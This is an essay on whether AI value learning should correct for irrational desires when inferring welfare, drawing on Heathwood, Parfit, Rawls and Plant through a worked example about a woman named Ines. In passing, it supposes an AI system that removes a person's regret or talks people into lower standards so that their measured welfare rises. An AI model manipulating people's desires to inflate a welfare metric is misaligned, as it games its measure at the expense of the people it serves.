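# Whether an AI must correct for irrationality when it infers a person's welfare from their desires

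## The question, the terms and one example

Value learning is a branch of AI research in which a system infers what people want or value instead of receiving a fixed goal from its designers. According to the desire theory of welfare, a position in moral philosophy, a person's life goes well for them to the extent that they get what they desire. Together, these ideas suggest that a machine might benefit someone by learning what they want and helping to bring it about. But people want some things because they have their facts wrong. They also want things that clash with their other plans, or that they think they would be better off without. Whether a system should correct for such desires before it infers a person's welfare depends partly on what welfare is and partly on how anyone finds out what another person wants.

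### Welfare and desire

Welfare, which many philosophers call "well-being", means how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains it as what is ultimately good *for* someone. The serenity of a Vermeer is good, but not good for the painting, and a gift to charity may be morally good whether or not it makes the giver better off. Philosophers usually divide theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Objective-list theorists hold that it consists in goods such as knowledge and friendship, whose value need not depend on anyone wanting them. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants.

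In the simplest desire theory, described in Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, people benefit when they get what they want and are harmed when they do not. The stronger the desire, the larger the benefit or harm. A person benefits when the thing they wanted happens, even if they do not feel satisfied or never learn of it. Most desire theorists count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. If a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she has planned a ski trip, and she then cancels the trip, the snow does not benefit her. To assess a whole life, some theorists add up all its satisfactions and frustrations, while others ask which life, taken as a whole, the person most wants to lead. Much of the theory's appeal comes from the thought that nobody can benefit a person by giving her things she does not care about and never will.

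Economists turned to desires for the more practical reason that pleasure and pain are hard to measure, whereas people's choices can be observed and seem to reveal their preferences. In 1920, A. C. Pigou still took welfare to consist in states of consciousness, and he used desires, measured in money, to gauge those states indirectly. Heathwood reports that later welfare economists dropped this view and came to regard the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself.

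Correcting for irrationality is easier to justify if an AI system follows Pigou than if it follows his successors. For Pigou, a desire is evidence of welfare, and a desire that rests on a mistake is plainly worse evidence. For his successors, satisfying the desire is itself the benefit, so anyone who wants to exclude irrational desires has to explain why satisfying them does the person no good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the later view has the order backwards, since people want to write a great novel because they think it worth doing.

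### Value learning

Designers who write down a goal for a capable system are likely to get it slightly wrong, and small errors can produce bad results. The 2018 essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes an alternative in which the system learns the goal from data about human behaviour. The system learns a reward function (the essay mostly calls it a utility function), which gives each outcome or action a number for how much people want it. It then acts to maximise the expected total. Inverse reinforcement learning, a closely related technique, estimates such a function from people's choices.

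The word "ambitious" distinguishes this approach from imitation. A system that imitates a person can at best match that person, and it will also copy their mistakes. Ambitious value learning is supposed to capture what people care about, so that a more capable system can pursue it better than they could. The essay's author makes generous assumptions, including unlimited computing power and data, and still doubts that it is the right goal.

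A reward function learned in this way represents desires. Treating a high score as a gain in welfare requires a further assumption, and the desire theory of welfare is the most direct one.

### Ines

Ines wants to walk every street of her city and has built her life around doing so. This is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called a global desire, a desire about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. Her wish for a coffee along the way is a local desire. Her life plan consists of the global desire and the intentions by which she orders her life around it.

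In version A of the story she cannot give a reason for the project. In version B she falsely believes that she will receive a prize at the end. In version C she also plans to emigrate next year, and she cannot do both. In every version she plays a game on her phone most evenings and regrets it each morning.

The philosophical literature has stranger examples than hers. *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* (Bruckner 2016) collects several, including John Rawls's man who wants to count the blades of grass in park squares and Susan Wolf's person who wants to copy out *War and Peace* by hand.

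### Four kinds of irrationality

Version B depends on a false belief. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, describes a thirsty person who wants to drink from a river without knowing that it is polluted. "Irrational" is a harsh word for this desire, since the person may have reasoned well from what they knew. Hubin (1991) explains in *Irrational Desires* that David Hume set a stricter test, by which a desire is irrational only if it rests on an irrational belief, as when someone wants a garlic necklace because they believe in vampires. Whether or not the desire to drink counts as irrational, the facts are grounds for criticising it.

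How to treat version B depends largely on why Ines wants to walk the streets. If she wants to do so only to win the prize, the walking is like the skier's snow, and most desire theorists would not count her desire for it in the first place. Hubin describes a similar case, in which an investor wants shares in a company called Megamotors only because she expects them to make her money. A friend who knows that the shares are about to crash should advise her based on her aim of making money, not her belief about how to do it. If Ines has come to love the walking for its own sake, the missing prize removes only one of her two motives. False beliefs and gaps in knowledge can also affect desires for things wanted for their own sake. Heathwood imagines someone who badly wants a slice of cherry pie for its own sake and does not know that they have recently developed a severe allergy to cherries.

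In version C, Ines's irrationality is a conflict among her attitudes. She plans to finish the streets and she plans to leave, and if she knows that she cannot do both, her plans are inconsistent, whatever one thinks of walking or emigration. Conflicting desires alone would not be irrational, since a person can sensibly want to go to the dentist and also want not to. An outsider can see that her plans are inconsistent without judging which life would be better for her, so the inconsistency does not show which plan she should give up.

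The phone game looks like a case of weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* defines this as acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgement, where "better judgement" means only the person's own view of which option is better overall. Plato's Socrates denied that anyone does this. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) discusses Richard Holton's rival account, in which the central cases are people who fail to act on their intentions. Holton counts a change of intention as weak only if the person should not have made it.

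Ines's regret does not by itself meet either definition. If she thinks in the evening that the game is a fine way to unwind, and changes her mind only the next morning, she never acts against the judgement she holds at the time. If she has never resolved to stop, she has broken no resolution. Regret that returns every morning is fairly good evidence that she holds a standing judgement against the game, but an observer still has to infer that judgement from the regret.

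The remaining case is wanting something for no reason, and philosophers disagree about whether this is irrational at all. In version A, Ines has made no factual error and her plans do not conflict, but she cannot say what is good about walking every street.

Parfit thought that some patterns of concern are open to criticism because they are arbitrary. His example, quoted in *Examples of irrational desires* (2007), is a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. On Tuesdays this man cares in the ordinary way about what is happening to him, but he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so he would rather schedule agony for a Tuesday than a slight ache for a Wednesday. *Examples of irrational desires* calls this preference irrational because it is ad hoc and fails to treat like cases alike. Ines also draws an arbitrary line, at the city limits, beyond which streets stop mattering to her. But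 people who support the local football team or collect the stamps of a single country draw arbitrary lines too, so if arbitrariness is enough to condemn version A, it is enough to condemn many ordinary interests.

Bruckner proposes a less demanding test, on which satisfying a desire adds to a person's welfare if and only if she could, when asked, describe what she wants in a way that lets others see what she sees in it. Someone who wants to watch the sunset passes if she can say that the colours are gorgeous, but not if she can say only that watching it is a habit from childhood. Ines fails this test in version A, but she would pass if she could say, for instance, that she likes finding out how the neighbourhoods join up.

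Hubin rejects the charge against such desires. He allows that a desire can be irrational because of its effects, as when a taste for the late show keeps someone from things that matter more to her. But he denies that a basic desire, one that no other desire motivates, can be irrational in a way that stops it from giving its owner a reason to act. Basic desires are common, and the desire for a drink of water is normally one of them. Hubin's argument is about reasons for action, though, and a person might have a reason to do something that adds nothing to her welfare. Bruckner calls the terrain between the two topics "treacherous". Even if Hubin is right that Ines has a reason to keep walking in version A, it takes a further argument to show that the walking is good for her.

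### Two places where rationality can enter

Rationality can be a condition that desires must meet to count towards welfare. It can also be an assumption an observer must make to find out what a person desires. Arguments about one role do not settle the other, as two imaginary situations show.

Even if a system had a complete and accurate list of Ines's desires and their strengths, somebody would still have to decide whether her project counts towards her welfare in version A, or in version B if she has come to want the walking for its own sake. Heathwood defends an actual-desire theory, which counts intrinsic desires whether or not they are informed or rational. Other philosophers count only idealised desires, the ones Ines would have if she were informed and made no errors in reasoning.

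Now suppose that everyone agrees with Heathwood, and that the system has no list, only a record of where Ines walks and what she does on her phone. Most evenings she plays the game. If the system's designers assumed that people always choose what they most want, it will conclude that on those evenings she wants to play the game more than she wants to do anything else she could be doing. If they allowed for lapses and for her regret, it may conclude that she would rather be rid of the game. The same record leads to different conclusions because the designers used different choice models, which are assumptions about how a person's desires produce their choices, including mistaken ones.

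An actual-desire theorist cannot skip this step, because the theory counts what Ines desires and not what she does. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?*, distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, in which a person is disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. He argues that only genuine attraction bears on welfare, though his distinction does not require a desire to be rational. Ines could want to play the phone game in either sense, and a record of how often she opens it will not show which.

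The same difficulty came up as an engineering problem in the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?* The essay's author argued that a system needs a good model of human mistakes if it is to do better for people than they do for themselves. One commenter suggested starting from what people want for their lives before they have worked out all their values. The author replied that this proposal also assumes a model of mistakes, in which people might be wrong in anything they do but not in what they say about how they want their lives to go. The commenter then admitted to being almost certainly mistaken about how they wanted their own life to go. If someone asked Ines the same question in version B, she would sincerely report a plan that she had made with a prize in mind.

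So a system that leaves the phone game out of its estimate of Ines's welfare might be setting aside a desire she really has because it is irrational, or it might be declining to attribute to her a desire she never had. In the first case, its designers need a theory of welfare that permits the exclusion. In the second, even someone who counts every desire can accept the omission, provided that the system has read her correctly.

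## Counting a person's desires as they are

### The theory

In the version that Heathwood defended in 2005, the actual-desire theory counts only intrinsic desires, which he calls "basic". Satisfying one is good in itself for the person by exactly the desire's intensity, and frustrating it is bad in itself by the same amount. The welfare in a life, or in any stretch of one, is the sum:

welfare = total intensity of satisfied desires − total intensity of frustrated desires

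A woman with one satisfied desire of intensity 5 and two frustrated desires of intensity 2 has a welfare of 1.

Heathwood adds that the person must still want the thing while they are getting it, a condition he calls concurrence. Someone who wants fame today and becomes famous tomorrow, after losing interest, has gained nothing. The benefit depends on how strongly they want the thing while they have it and how long the wanting and the having overlap, not on how long they wanted it beforehand. Since a desire can grow or fade during that time, he treats desires as existing at instants, or over very brief intervals, each with a single intensity.

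### The river and the dentist

People plainly want things that are bad for them, and many philosophers think this refutes the actual-desire theory. Heathwood puts their argument in a general form. Some desires are defective, in that satisfying them does not make the person better off. If the actual-desire theory were true, no desires would be defective. So the theory is false.

He replies that the argument conflates two ways of being bad for someone. A thing is intrinsically bad for a person if a life containing it is worse than an otherwise identical life without it. It is bad for them all things considered if, counting all its consequences, the life they would lead with it is worse than the life they would lead without it.

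If the thirsty person beside the polluted river does not drink, she has an unpleasant hour and then carries on as usual. If she drinks, she enjoys the next few minutes, then falls ill and cannot do most of what she wants. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her desire to quench her thirst has an intensity of 6 and that the illness frustrates desires with a total intensity of 20. Drinking then comes to 6 − 20 = −14, and going thirsty comes to −6. So on the actual-desire theory her desire to drink is defective, all things considered, and the critics are wrong that the theory has no room for defective desires.

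The critics may mean that quenching her thirst is bad in itself. Heathwood tests this by imagining that both lives end a few minutes after the choice, before any illness begins. The life in which she quenches her thirst is then clearly better than the one that ends with a parched throat. On this reading, the desire is not defective, so the argument fails at its first step.

The person in the dentist case has all the facts. He knows he needs a tooth drilled and that going is in his long-term interest, but he is weak-willed and does not want to go. Staying at home satisfies his desire to avoid the drill but later leaves him with toothache and meals he cannot eat. If he were going to die right after the appointment regardless, he would be better off spending his last minutes on something else.

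This is why Heathwood thinks irrational desires don't need to be filtered out. Satisfying the desire to skip the dentist is bad for a person overall because it leads to a toothache, and the total already counts the toothache. If the desire were excluded as irrational, going to the dentist would still be better for him. The only difference would be that avoiding an afternoon of drilling no longer counted as any good to him.

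The filter does change the verdict when an irrational desire is strong and the later costs are small. If the man's dread is intense enough and the toothache mild enough, the actual-desire theory implies that he is better off staying home. A philosopher who regards the dread as a kind of error will reject this conclusion. The river and dentist cases do not settle the disagreement, because the later costs are large in both.

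Counting desires as they are is also different from doing what people ask. A system that counted every desire would still warn the woman at the river. Heathwood (2019) distinguishes what a person now prefers from what is best for them with the example of a man who diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five strangers. The man gets the outcome he most prefers, but it is a poor one for him because he dies and will satisfy no more desires.

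### Desires that are pointless, implanted or self-punishing

The appeal to later harm doesn't help with desires that cause none, such as the desire of Rawls's man to count blades of grass. Heathwood asks what it could mean to call the counting pointless. The man wants to count for its own sake, so the counting doesn't fail as a means to something else, and it isn't morally bad. Heathwood agrees that it lacks excellence, but he rates a life's excellence separately from its welfare. The grass-counter's life ranks low in excellence, but stopping him from counting would probably still harm him.

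Heathwood supports this reply, which could otherwise look like a way to dismiss any objection, with a comparison in which only the worth of the thing desired varies. Twin brothers sit in a dentist's waiting room, one enjoying the piped-in music and the other listening to Mozart on headphones. They want their music equally strongly and enjoy it equally. The first brother's taste may be worse, but it is hard to say how he is worse off. A critic who thinks that excellence is itself part of welfare can still disagree, but has to explain what the first brother is losing. On Heathwood's view, Ines's walking counts in full even in version A, where she can give no reason for it.

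Advertising can produce desires too, but on Heathwood's view a desire's origin makes no difference in itself. He imagines watching late-night infomercials until he wants nothing more than a vacuum device that cuts hair. Often the buyer loses interest when the parcel arrives, and then he gains nothing, because concurrence requires that he still want the device when he has it. If he likes it but has broken his budget, the purchase may be bad for him overall. If he likes it and can afford it, it benefits him, and Heathwood accepts this on anti-paternalist grounds. Some may object that the buyer does not "really" want the device. Heathwood answers that this can only mean that the desire conflicts with many of the buyer's other desires, and the sum already includes that conflict.

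The desire to be badly off looks harder. A man who feels guilty about past crimes takes a tedious job to punish himself, and it makes him miserable. According to Heathwood, being bored involves wanting to be doing something else, so the man has many frustrated desires and one satisfied desire, which is to be badly off. The satisfied desire must weigh less than the frustrated ones, or he would not be badly off. So satisfying it is necessarily bad for him all things considered, although it is good in itself.

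But suppose his desire that his welfare be negative has an intensity of 10, and outweighs his two frustrated desires of intensity 3, which bring him to −6. If his welfare is negative, the stronger desire is satisfied and he rises to +4. But then his welfare is no longer negative, so that desire is frustrated and he drops below zero again. Heathwood points out that this is a puzzle about desire in general, since it arises without any theory of welfare, for instance with a person whose only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied. He leaves it unsolved, and until somebody solves it, the theory assigns this man no consistent level of welfare.

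### Being disposed to pursue something and being attracted to it

Heathwood later restricted the desires that count toward welfare to genuine attractions, based on cases in which people freely do what does not appeal to them. In one, taken from Justin Gosling, a man longs for a walk in the country but goes, with a sinking heart, to comfort a depressed acquaintance. He most wants to make the visit in the behavioural sense, since he chooses it, but in the sense of genuine attraction he does not want to make it at all. The strength of a behavioural desire depends on what the person would choose, which may give only a ranking, while the strength of an attraction depends on how much the thing appeals to them.

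The distinction changes how we assess the welfare of a smoker who has resolved to quit and resists his cravings for a month. In the behavioural sense, he most wants not to smoke, and he gets this at every moment, yet he would call the month dreadful. If only attraction counts, he is right, because his cravings went unmet and not smoking held no appeal. The benefit comes decades later, when he does not have cancer.

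Heathwood leaves out some desires, but he is not correcting for irrationality. In the smoker's case, he excludes the resolve, which is the more rational of the smoker's two desires, and counts in full the craving, which the smoker thinks he would be better off without. A filter for rationality would tend to do the reverse.

The restriction still makes an observer's work harder. Heathwood grants that attraction is harder to measure than behavioural desire, because people do not always choose what attracts them, but he replies that being easy to measure does not make a theory of welfare more likely to be true. His reply answers economists who prefer the behavioural sense of desire because it can be measured, but it does not give an AI that infers welfare anything else to measure.

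One objection is that the restriction excludes too much. A being could have goals and pursue them but find nothing appealing. If it set out to win a game of chess and won, it would seem better off than if it had lost. Heathwood suspects that people who think so are picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who does care about things. He thinks a being that found nothing appealing would gain nothing by winning, just as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gained nothing.

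He has also come to doubt that only basic desires count. A father who badly wants to see straight A's on his son's report card seems to benefit when he sees them, even if he wants them only for what they lead to. If that is right, Ines in version B might benefit from finishing a street when finishing it thrills her, even if it thrills her only because it brings the imaginary prize closer.

### Desires about other things, and desires without reasons

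Heathwood thought the theory "probably false" when he published his 2005 defence of it, because of what he calls remote desires. In Parfit's example, someone meets a sick stranger once on a train and wants the stranger to recover. If the stranger recovers years later without that person knowing, the theory implies that the person's life has gone better.

Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, accepts that implication. He adds up intensities in the same way but counts all desires, basic or not, and drops the concurrence condition. He wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and holds that one atom more or less could make his life better or worse. Critics object that nothing about *him* would differ. Lukas answers that welfare concerns how good a person's life is for that person, and that whether the world is as the person wants it is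 part of what that life is like.

He also argues that restrictions on which desires count tend not to exclude the ones they are meant to exclude. Counting only informed desires may not exclude the wish for the stranger's recovery, since that wish may be well informed. Nor does it help to count only desires about one's own life, since a person can want to live in a world in which the stranger recovers. Bruckner reports that Lukas makes the conclusion easier to accept by noting that the wish about atoms is "just one measly desire" among a vast number. Bruckner replies that this does not work for someone who has built his whole life around collecting lint.

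Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, proposes a restriction that does handle the case of the stranger. Philosophers usually describe a desire by who has it, what it is for and how strong it is. Barrett adds its target, the person for whose sake one has it, and takes this to be a basic psychological fact. For example, a father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his own. On Barrett's proposal, something is good for a person to the extent that they desire it *for their own sake*. The stranger's recovery therefore does not benefit the person who wished for it, because they wanted it for the stranger's sake. A parent can benefit when a child does well, because parents usually want this for their own sake too.

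One objection is that the proposal is circular, because if wanting something for my own sake just means wanting it because it is good for me, then the proposal explains welfare in terms of welfare. Barrett replies that wanting something for a person's sake is different from wanting it because it is good for them. A parent can tell a grown-up child who is living happily and badly, without contradiction, "I want you to be a good person, for your sake, even if it makes you worse off." The reply seems sound, but it leaves the notion of a target unexplained, and an observer would often struggle to tell two targets apart, since the father may cheer equally loudly either way. Barrett also leaves the problem of worthless desires to others. His restriction has nothing to do with rationality, and it counts Ines's project in version A toward her welfare as long as she wants to walk the streets for her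 own sake.

Bruckner's test requires that she be able to describe what she sees in the walking. This comes closer to a demand for rationality, though a mild one. The grass-counter passes if he can say that counting is soothing, like a walk on the beach, even if his listeners don't find it appealing themselves. "I like it" is enough from a heavy metal fan, because people understand taking pleasure in music, but not from someone who "just likes" cutting their arms and can say nothing more.

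The test works poorly for people who are bad at explaining themselves. Bruckner considers a woman who wants to walk on the beach but cannot say why. He concludes that the walk is not good for her if she cannot even confirm reasons that others suggest. This is hard to believe if she comes home happy every time. His case for the test starts from a woman who watches the sunset out of mere habit. Heathwood's restriction gives the same answer in that case for a simpler reason, because the sunset does not attract her. In version A, Ines may be as inarticulate as the woman on the beach and still love the walking.

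### Desires that come and go

Because of concurrence, a desire counts only at the strength it has while the person is getting what they want. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, objects that this gives passing moods too much weight. For a minute, an enraged driver may want to shout at another motorist more strongly than a writer wants to finish a book she has worked on for years. The theory then implies that shouting benefits the driver more than finishing the book benefits the writer. It also implies that if the writer's enthusiasm dips just before the last sentence, finishing the book does her less good than it would have moments earlier.

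Heathwood's treatment of desires as instants makes this worse. If an instant lasts one second, someone who wants to play football for ninety minutes has 5,400 satisfactions in a row, while the writer gets one from finishing her book. She may get more if she goes on being glad to have finished it, but Mariqueo-Russell notes that this is little help to a person who achieves a lifelong aim shortly before death.

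Mariqueo-Russell would instead multiply a desire's average strength over its lifetime by how long the person has held it, with each extra unit of time adding less than the one before. The driver's urge then counts for less because it is brief, whether or not it is irrational, and an irrational desire that someone has held for decades counts for more. The main objection is that the rule rewards delay. A person who wants to go for a run at some point today would do better to wait until evening, because the desire would be older when she satisfied it. Mariqueo-Russell answers that the frustration of waiting offsets the gain for urgent desires, such as thirst, but accepts the result for the run. An AI system following this rule would have some reason to delay whatever people do not mind waiting for.

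It is also unclear how to apply the rule to a habit. If Ines has a new craving for her phone game each evening, each craving is fleeting and counts for little. If she instead has one desire to play that has lasted for years, it may count for as much as her desire to walk the streets.

### Forecasting Ines's evenings

A system that adopts the actual-desire theory does not have to judge whether a desire is rational. It does have to predict, for each action it might take, which desires the person will later have, how strong they will be and whether the world will satisfy them. Asking the person how they feel would not be enough. Lukas recalls Thomas Nagel's example of a businessman who feels fine but does not have what he wants, because his family and colleagues only pretend to love and respect him.

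In version C the system would estimate how Ines's life would go if she stayed to finish the streets and how it would go if she emigrated, then compare the totals, without needing to resolve the conflict in her plans. It would treat her evenings the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the game attracts her with an intensity of 4, that her regret the next morning has an intensity of 3, and that tiredness spoils her walking, which subtracts another 2. An evening of play then totals 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. If she does not play, the unmet craving counts as −4, and she reads a novel that she enjoys at 2, for a total of −2. Playing therefore scores slightly higher, even with her regret included.

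Suppose the craving would disappear after two weeks without the game. Over a hundred evenings, playing comes to −100. Stopping comes to −28 for the first fourteen evenings and +172 for the other eighty-six, for a total of +144. If the craving never faded, stopping would come to −200, and she would do better to keep playing. So whether the system should help her quit depends on a prediction about how quickly cravings fade.

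It also depends on what kind of regret she has. Heathwood holds that feeling guilty about something one has done involves a real desire not to have done it, so regret that includes such a feeling counts in the sum. If her regret is only a calm judgement that she ought to stop, it doesn't count, because it involves no attraction or aversion, and an evening of play rises from −1 to +2. If the game has no appeal and she opens it out of habit, the 4 for playing and the craving both drop out, and she is better off with the novel from the first evening.

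The forecast must also include desires that the system itself could create. Heathwood thinks that giving someone a new craving benefits them if they are truly attracted to its object, can easily get it and suffer no ill effects; he compares it to introducing them to a hobby. So besides helping Ines to quit, the system could try to stop her minding that she plays. If it removed her painful regret and changed nothing else, a hundred evenings of play would total +200, compared with +144 for quitting.

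## Counting desires about one's whole life, rational or not

In the sums for Ines's evenings, each craving and each morning's regret has its own weight, but what she wants her evenings as a whole to be like has no special status. On a global desire theory, only desires of this broader kind count, so her welfare depends on whether her life, or some large part of it, goes as she wants.

### Parfit's addict

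*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit 1984) uses an imaginary drug to argue for a theory of this kind. Someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with this drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you do not satisfy it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, so this will never happen. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your day will be the same as before.

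Most people would refuse, and would regret the addiction if someone forced it on them. But their wish to be free of it might be fairly weak, since the only practical nuisance is carrying the drug around. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this wish has an intensity of 3 and each morning's desire for the drug has an intensity of 9. If we add satisfied desires and subtract frustrated ones, the addict gains 9 − 3 = 6 every day, even if we count the regret again each morning. This implies that the person who injected them made their life better. Parfit finds that implausible, and people who aren't hedonists can agree with him.

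Parfit considers ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have, but pain is a counterexample. On his account, an experience is painful because the person does not want it while having it. Someone in agony intensely wants not to be in that state, and would certainly prefer not to have this desire, since without it the state would not hurt. Ignoring unwanted desires would therefore imply that agony could not be bad for anyone.

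Parfit's own solution is to count only global desires, which are desires about your life as a whole. In the addiction case, the only desires that count are your preference not to become an addict and, once addicted, your preference to be cured. He leaves out your desire for the drug each morning because you already took it into account when you formed your view of your whole life.

Counting only global desires excludes the addict's craving because it is local, without any test of whether it is rational. It excludes a sensible local desire for coffee for the same reason. So the theory often gives the answer that critics of irrational desires want when the person's considered view of their life already goes against the desire. But it still counts irrational desires that are global.

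Heathwood's restriction to genuine attraction also answers the addiction case, but only if the addict feels driven to inject each morning and finds nothing appealing in it. Parfit's second argument does not involve compulsion. He compares fifty years of extremely good life with a life that goes on indefinitely but is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures a day. If we add up local satisfactions, the long life eventually has the higher total. Parfit does not believe the long life would be better for him, and he thinks he would probably globally prefer the fifty years.

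On Parfit's theory, the best life for someone depends on the global desires they would have if they knew the relevant facts about the alternatives. Another theorist could drop the requirement of knowledge and still count only global desires. The verdict in the addiction case would be the same, because you know exactly what the drug will do.

### Rawls's plan and the man who counts grass

John Rawls also started from life as a whole, but he made rationality part of the theory. *Plan of life* (2015), a reference entry on his work, describes a life plan as a long-term scheme of activities that lets a person satisfy their interests, desires and final ends harmoniously, if circumstances are reasonably favourable. According to *Rational life plans* (2016), Rawls's main idea is that the most rational plan determines what is good for a person. On the test that Raibley (2013) spells out in *Values,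 Agency, and Welfare*, the ideal life for someone is the one they would prefer if they were fully informed and deliberated with full rationality, and their welfare depends on how closely their actual life resembles it.

Raibley thinks the test is hard to apply. It is unclear what full information and full rationality amount to, or whether they would improve anyone's preferences. The result may also depend on whether we test someone at 18, 50 or 85, since people's tastes change with age even if their reasoning doesn't improve. And the second-best life for a person may be nothing like the best. Suppose a woman's best life would be as a concert pianist and her second best as a shepherd. Life as a bitter piano teacher would have more in common with her best life than life as a contented shepherd would, but it is hard to believe she would be better off teaching.

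The test also fails to exclude pointless or cruel plans. In Parfit's retelling, Rawls's grass-counter knows that he could make great progress in a useful branch of applied mathematics, but he would still rather count blades of grass. He has no false beliefs to correct, and nothing in the story suggests that his desires conflict. Parfit also describes someone who knows the alternatives and would most prefer a life of secretly causing other people as much pain as possible.

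So dropping Rawls's test is a smaller loss than it may seem. The test would rule out a plan made in ignorance, but the grass-counter's plan counts towards his welfare whether or not we apply the test.

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, saw the same difficulty. He considered the view that a person's good is what they would now want if they accurately foresaw and vividly imagined all the consequences of every course open to them. Parfit notes that Sidgwick rejected this view and required that the person's desires also be in harmony with reason. That requirement can exclude counting grass, but only if we assume that some things are worth wanting and others are not, which brings the theory close to an objective list. Parfit thinks it is not an adequate defence of informed desires to say that real people who knew the facts would never want anything so bizarre, because we have already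 given up the theory once we agree that it gives the wrong answer about an imaginary man.

### Authority over one's own good

Without Rawls's test, a theorist needs some other reason to give global desires the last word. Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, finds it in the idea that people have authority over what makes their own lives go well. He arrives there by way of the life-satisfaction theory, on which a person's welfare consists in their overall judgement of how their life is going. (Surveys that ask for this judgement on a scale from 0 to 10 are a separate matter, since they might be useful even if the theory is false.)

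L. W. Sumner, the best-known defender of the life-satisfaction theory, presents it as a rival to desire theories, but Plant argues that it is itself a desire theory. He says a theory of welfare has to state what welfare consists in and why that is good for people. Life-satisfaction theorists can't say that satisfaction is good because it feels good, since every other pleasant feeling would then be good for the same reason. According to Plant, they can only say that each person decides what makes their own life go well. Global desire theorists give the same explanation for counting the addict's overall preference instead of the morning craving.

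Plant thinks that the two theories also agree on what welfare consists in. He argues that people can judge how their lives are going only by forming a view of how they want them to go and comparing their lives with that view. Daniel Haybron, another philosopher of welfare, had distinguished getting what you want from thinking that you are getting it. Plant replies that some desire theorists think the belief is what matters, and that Sumner holds that a person is not doing well if their satisfaction depends on false information.

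The argument is persuasive about people who take stock of their lives, but many people don't. Ines may have wanted for years to walk every street and never have judged how her life was going. Raibley notes that the life-satisfaction theory seems to give such a person no level of welfare, whereas a global desire theorist can point to what she wants. Parfit's global desires also include desires about parts of a life. Plant's objections therefore apply to the global theory only where they concern a person's authority, not where they depend on the act of judging.

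### Philosopher, King

Plant's first objection is to treating your opinion of your own life as authoritative. Suppose you decided yesterday that all that matters is having studied some philosophy. You have studied some, so you concluded that your life could not be going better. Today you decide that all that matters is being King of England. You are not, so you conclude that your life could not be going worse. If your opinion is authoritative, your welfare fell overnight from the maximum to the minimum, though only your opinion had changed.

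Conversely, people who want a better life could keep the same job, health and friendships and revise their standards until their life met them. Plant suggests that even people who doubt the theory should do this, since it takes little effort and would give them the best possible life if the theory were true. Hedonists don't face this problem, because deciding to be happy does not make anyone happy.

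*The Desire Machine* presents a more drastic version. After a minor operation, a person wants everything that happens. None of her desires is frustrated again, and she sinks into lethargy because she no longer wants to change anything. On the simple desire theory, she is better off. A global theorist has to agree if the operation also changes what she wants for her life as a whole. An AI system that measured welfare this way could raise people's measured welfare by persuading them to expect less.

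A global desire theorist can reply that announcing a new standard is not the same as wanting something. Someone who tells himself that only being king matters probably hasn't come to want it. Plant considers a similar reply, that a person must sincerely hold the standard, and answers with the example of a gay man from a deeply religious family who cannot shake the belief that his actions are wrong, though he would like to. If his sincere belief determines his welfare, his life goes badly by a standard he wishes he didn't have. If his reflective opinion does, people can again change their welfare by changing their minds.

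Parfit's example of the addict suggests an answer. The man's wish to be free of the belief may be a settled desire about his whole life. If so, he has to live with the belief much as the addict lives with the craving. But this answer works only if we can tell which of his attitudes is the settled one.

### Sumner's two conditions, and stability

Sumner tries to keep people's authority over their own welfare while limiting it. On his view, satisfaction with one's life counts only if it is authentic, which requires the person to be informed and autonomous. A man who is content only because he does not know that his partner is unfaithful is not informed, and someone whose contentment is the product of manipulation is not autonomous.

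Plant accepts that these conditions are compatible with personal authority, since they restrict how people reach their verdicts and not what the verdicts are. He objects that they do not stop a person from changing their mind for no reason. The would-be king, for example, is neither misinformed nor manipulated. This objection seems right, but the conditions do deal with the desire machine, and with an AI system that talks people into lower standards, if its persuasion counts as manipulation. It is less clear whether they deal with someone who slowly gives up on what she cannot have. The information condition also brings back part of a rationality test, since it excludes satisfaction based on a false belief.

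A theorist could deal with the would-be king by requiring stability. Raibley describes a theory on which people benefit from realising their values. To value something, a person must have a lasting attachment to it that shapes her feelings and deliberations. She must also stably identify with that attachment, meaning that she sees it as representing who she is and wants to be. Passing urges, such as the urge to knock down icicles, do not count as values, and neither does a standard someone adopted this morning. Because it is hard to change what one really cares about, a person also cannot quickly get a perfect life by changing her values. The theory does not require full rationality, but it does require that a person know what the thing she values is like.

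Requiring desires to be stable rules out sudden changes but not slow ones, so someone who gradually comes to want only what she already has would meet the requirement. Stability is also no particular sign of good sense, since people can stay attached to a foolish project for decades.

### Whether a plan has to be coherent

Michael Bratman's theory of planning explains why a passing opinion is not yet a plan. It treats plans as commitments. Someone who has planned to do something regards the matter as settled and does not reopen it without a reason. The theory is about intention and action, not welfare, but a global theorist can borrow from it. If only such commitments count, a man does not lose his old plan by having a new thought about the throne.

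Bratman also holds that a person's plans should be coherent. She should be able to carry them out together, given what she believes, and she should settle on the means to her ends in time to act. These requirements may reintroduce a rationality condition under another name.

Having a life plan takes some coherence, but only a little. Someone who announces a new aim for her life every hour and acts on none of them has no life plan. Ines has one because she keeps a map, crosses off streets and leaves her weekends free, even if she cannot say why she does it or believes in a prize that does not exist. In version C she violates Bratman's demand that her plans fit together, but she is inconsistent in this way only because she really has both plans. The need for this much coherence does not show that a plan must be rational for carrying it out to be good for her.

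A global theorist also needs coherence to rank lives. Suppose Ines preferred staying to emigrating, emigrating to joining a convent, and joining a convent to staying. There would then be no life that she most wanted, so the theory could not identify the best one for her.

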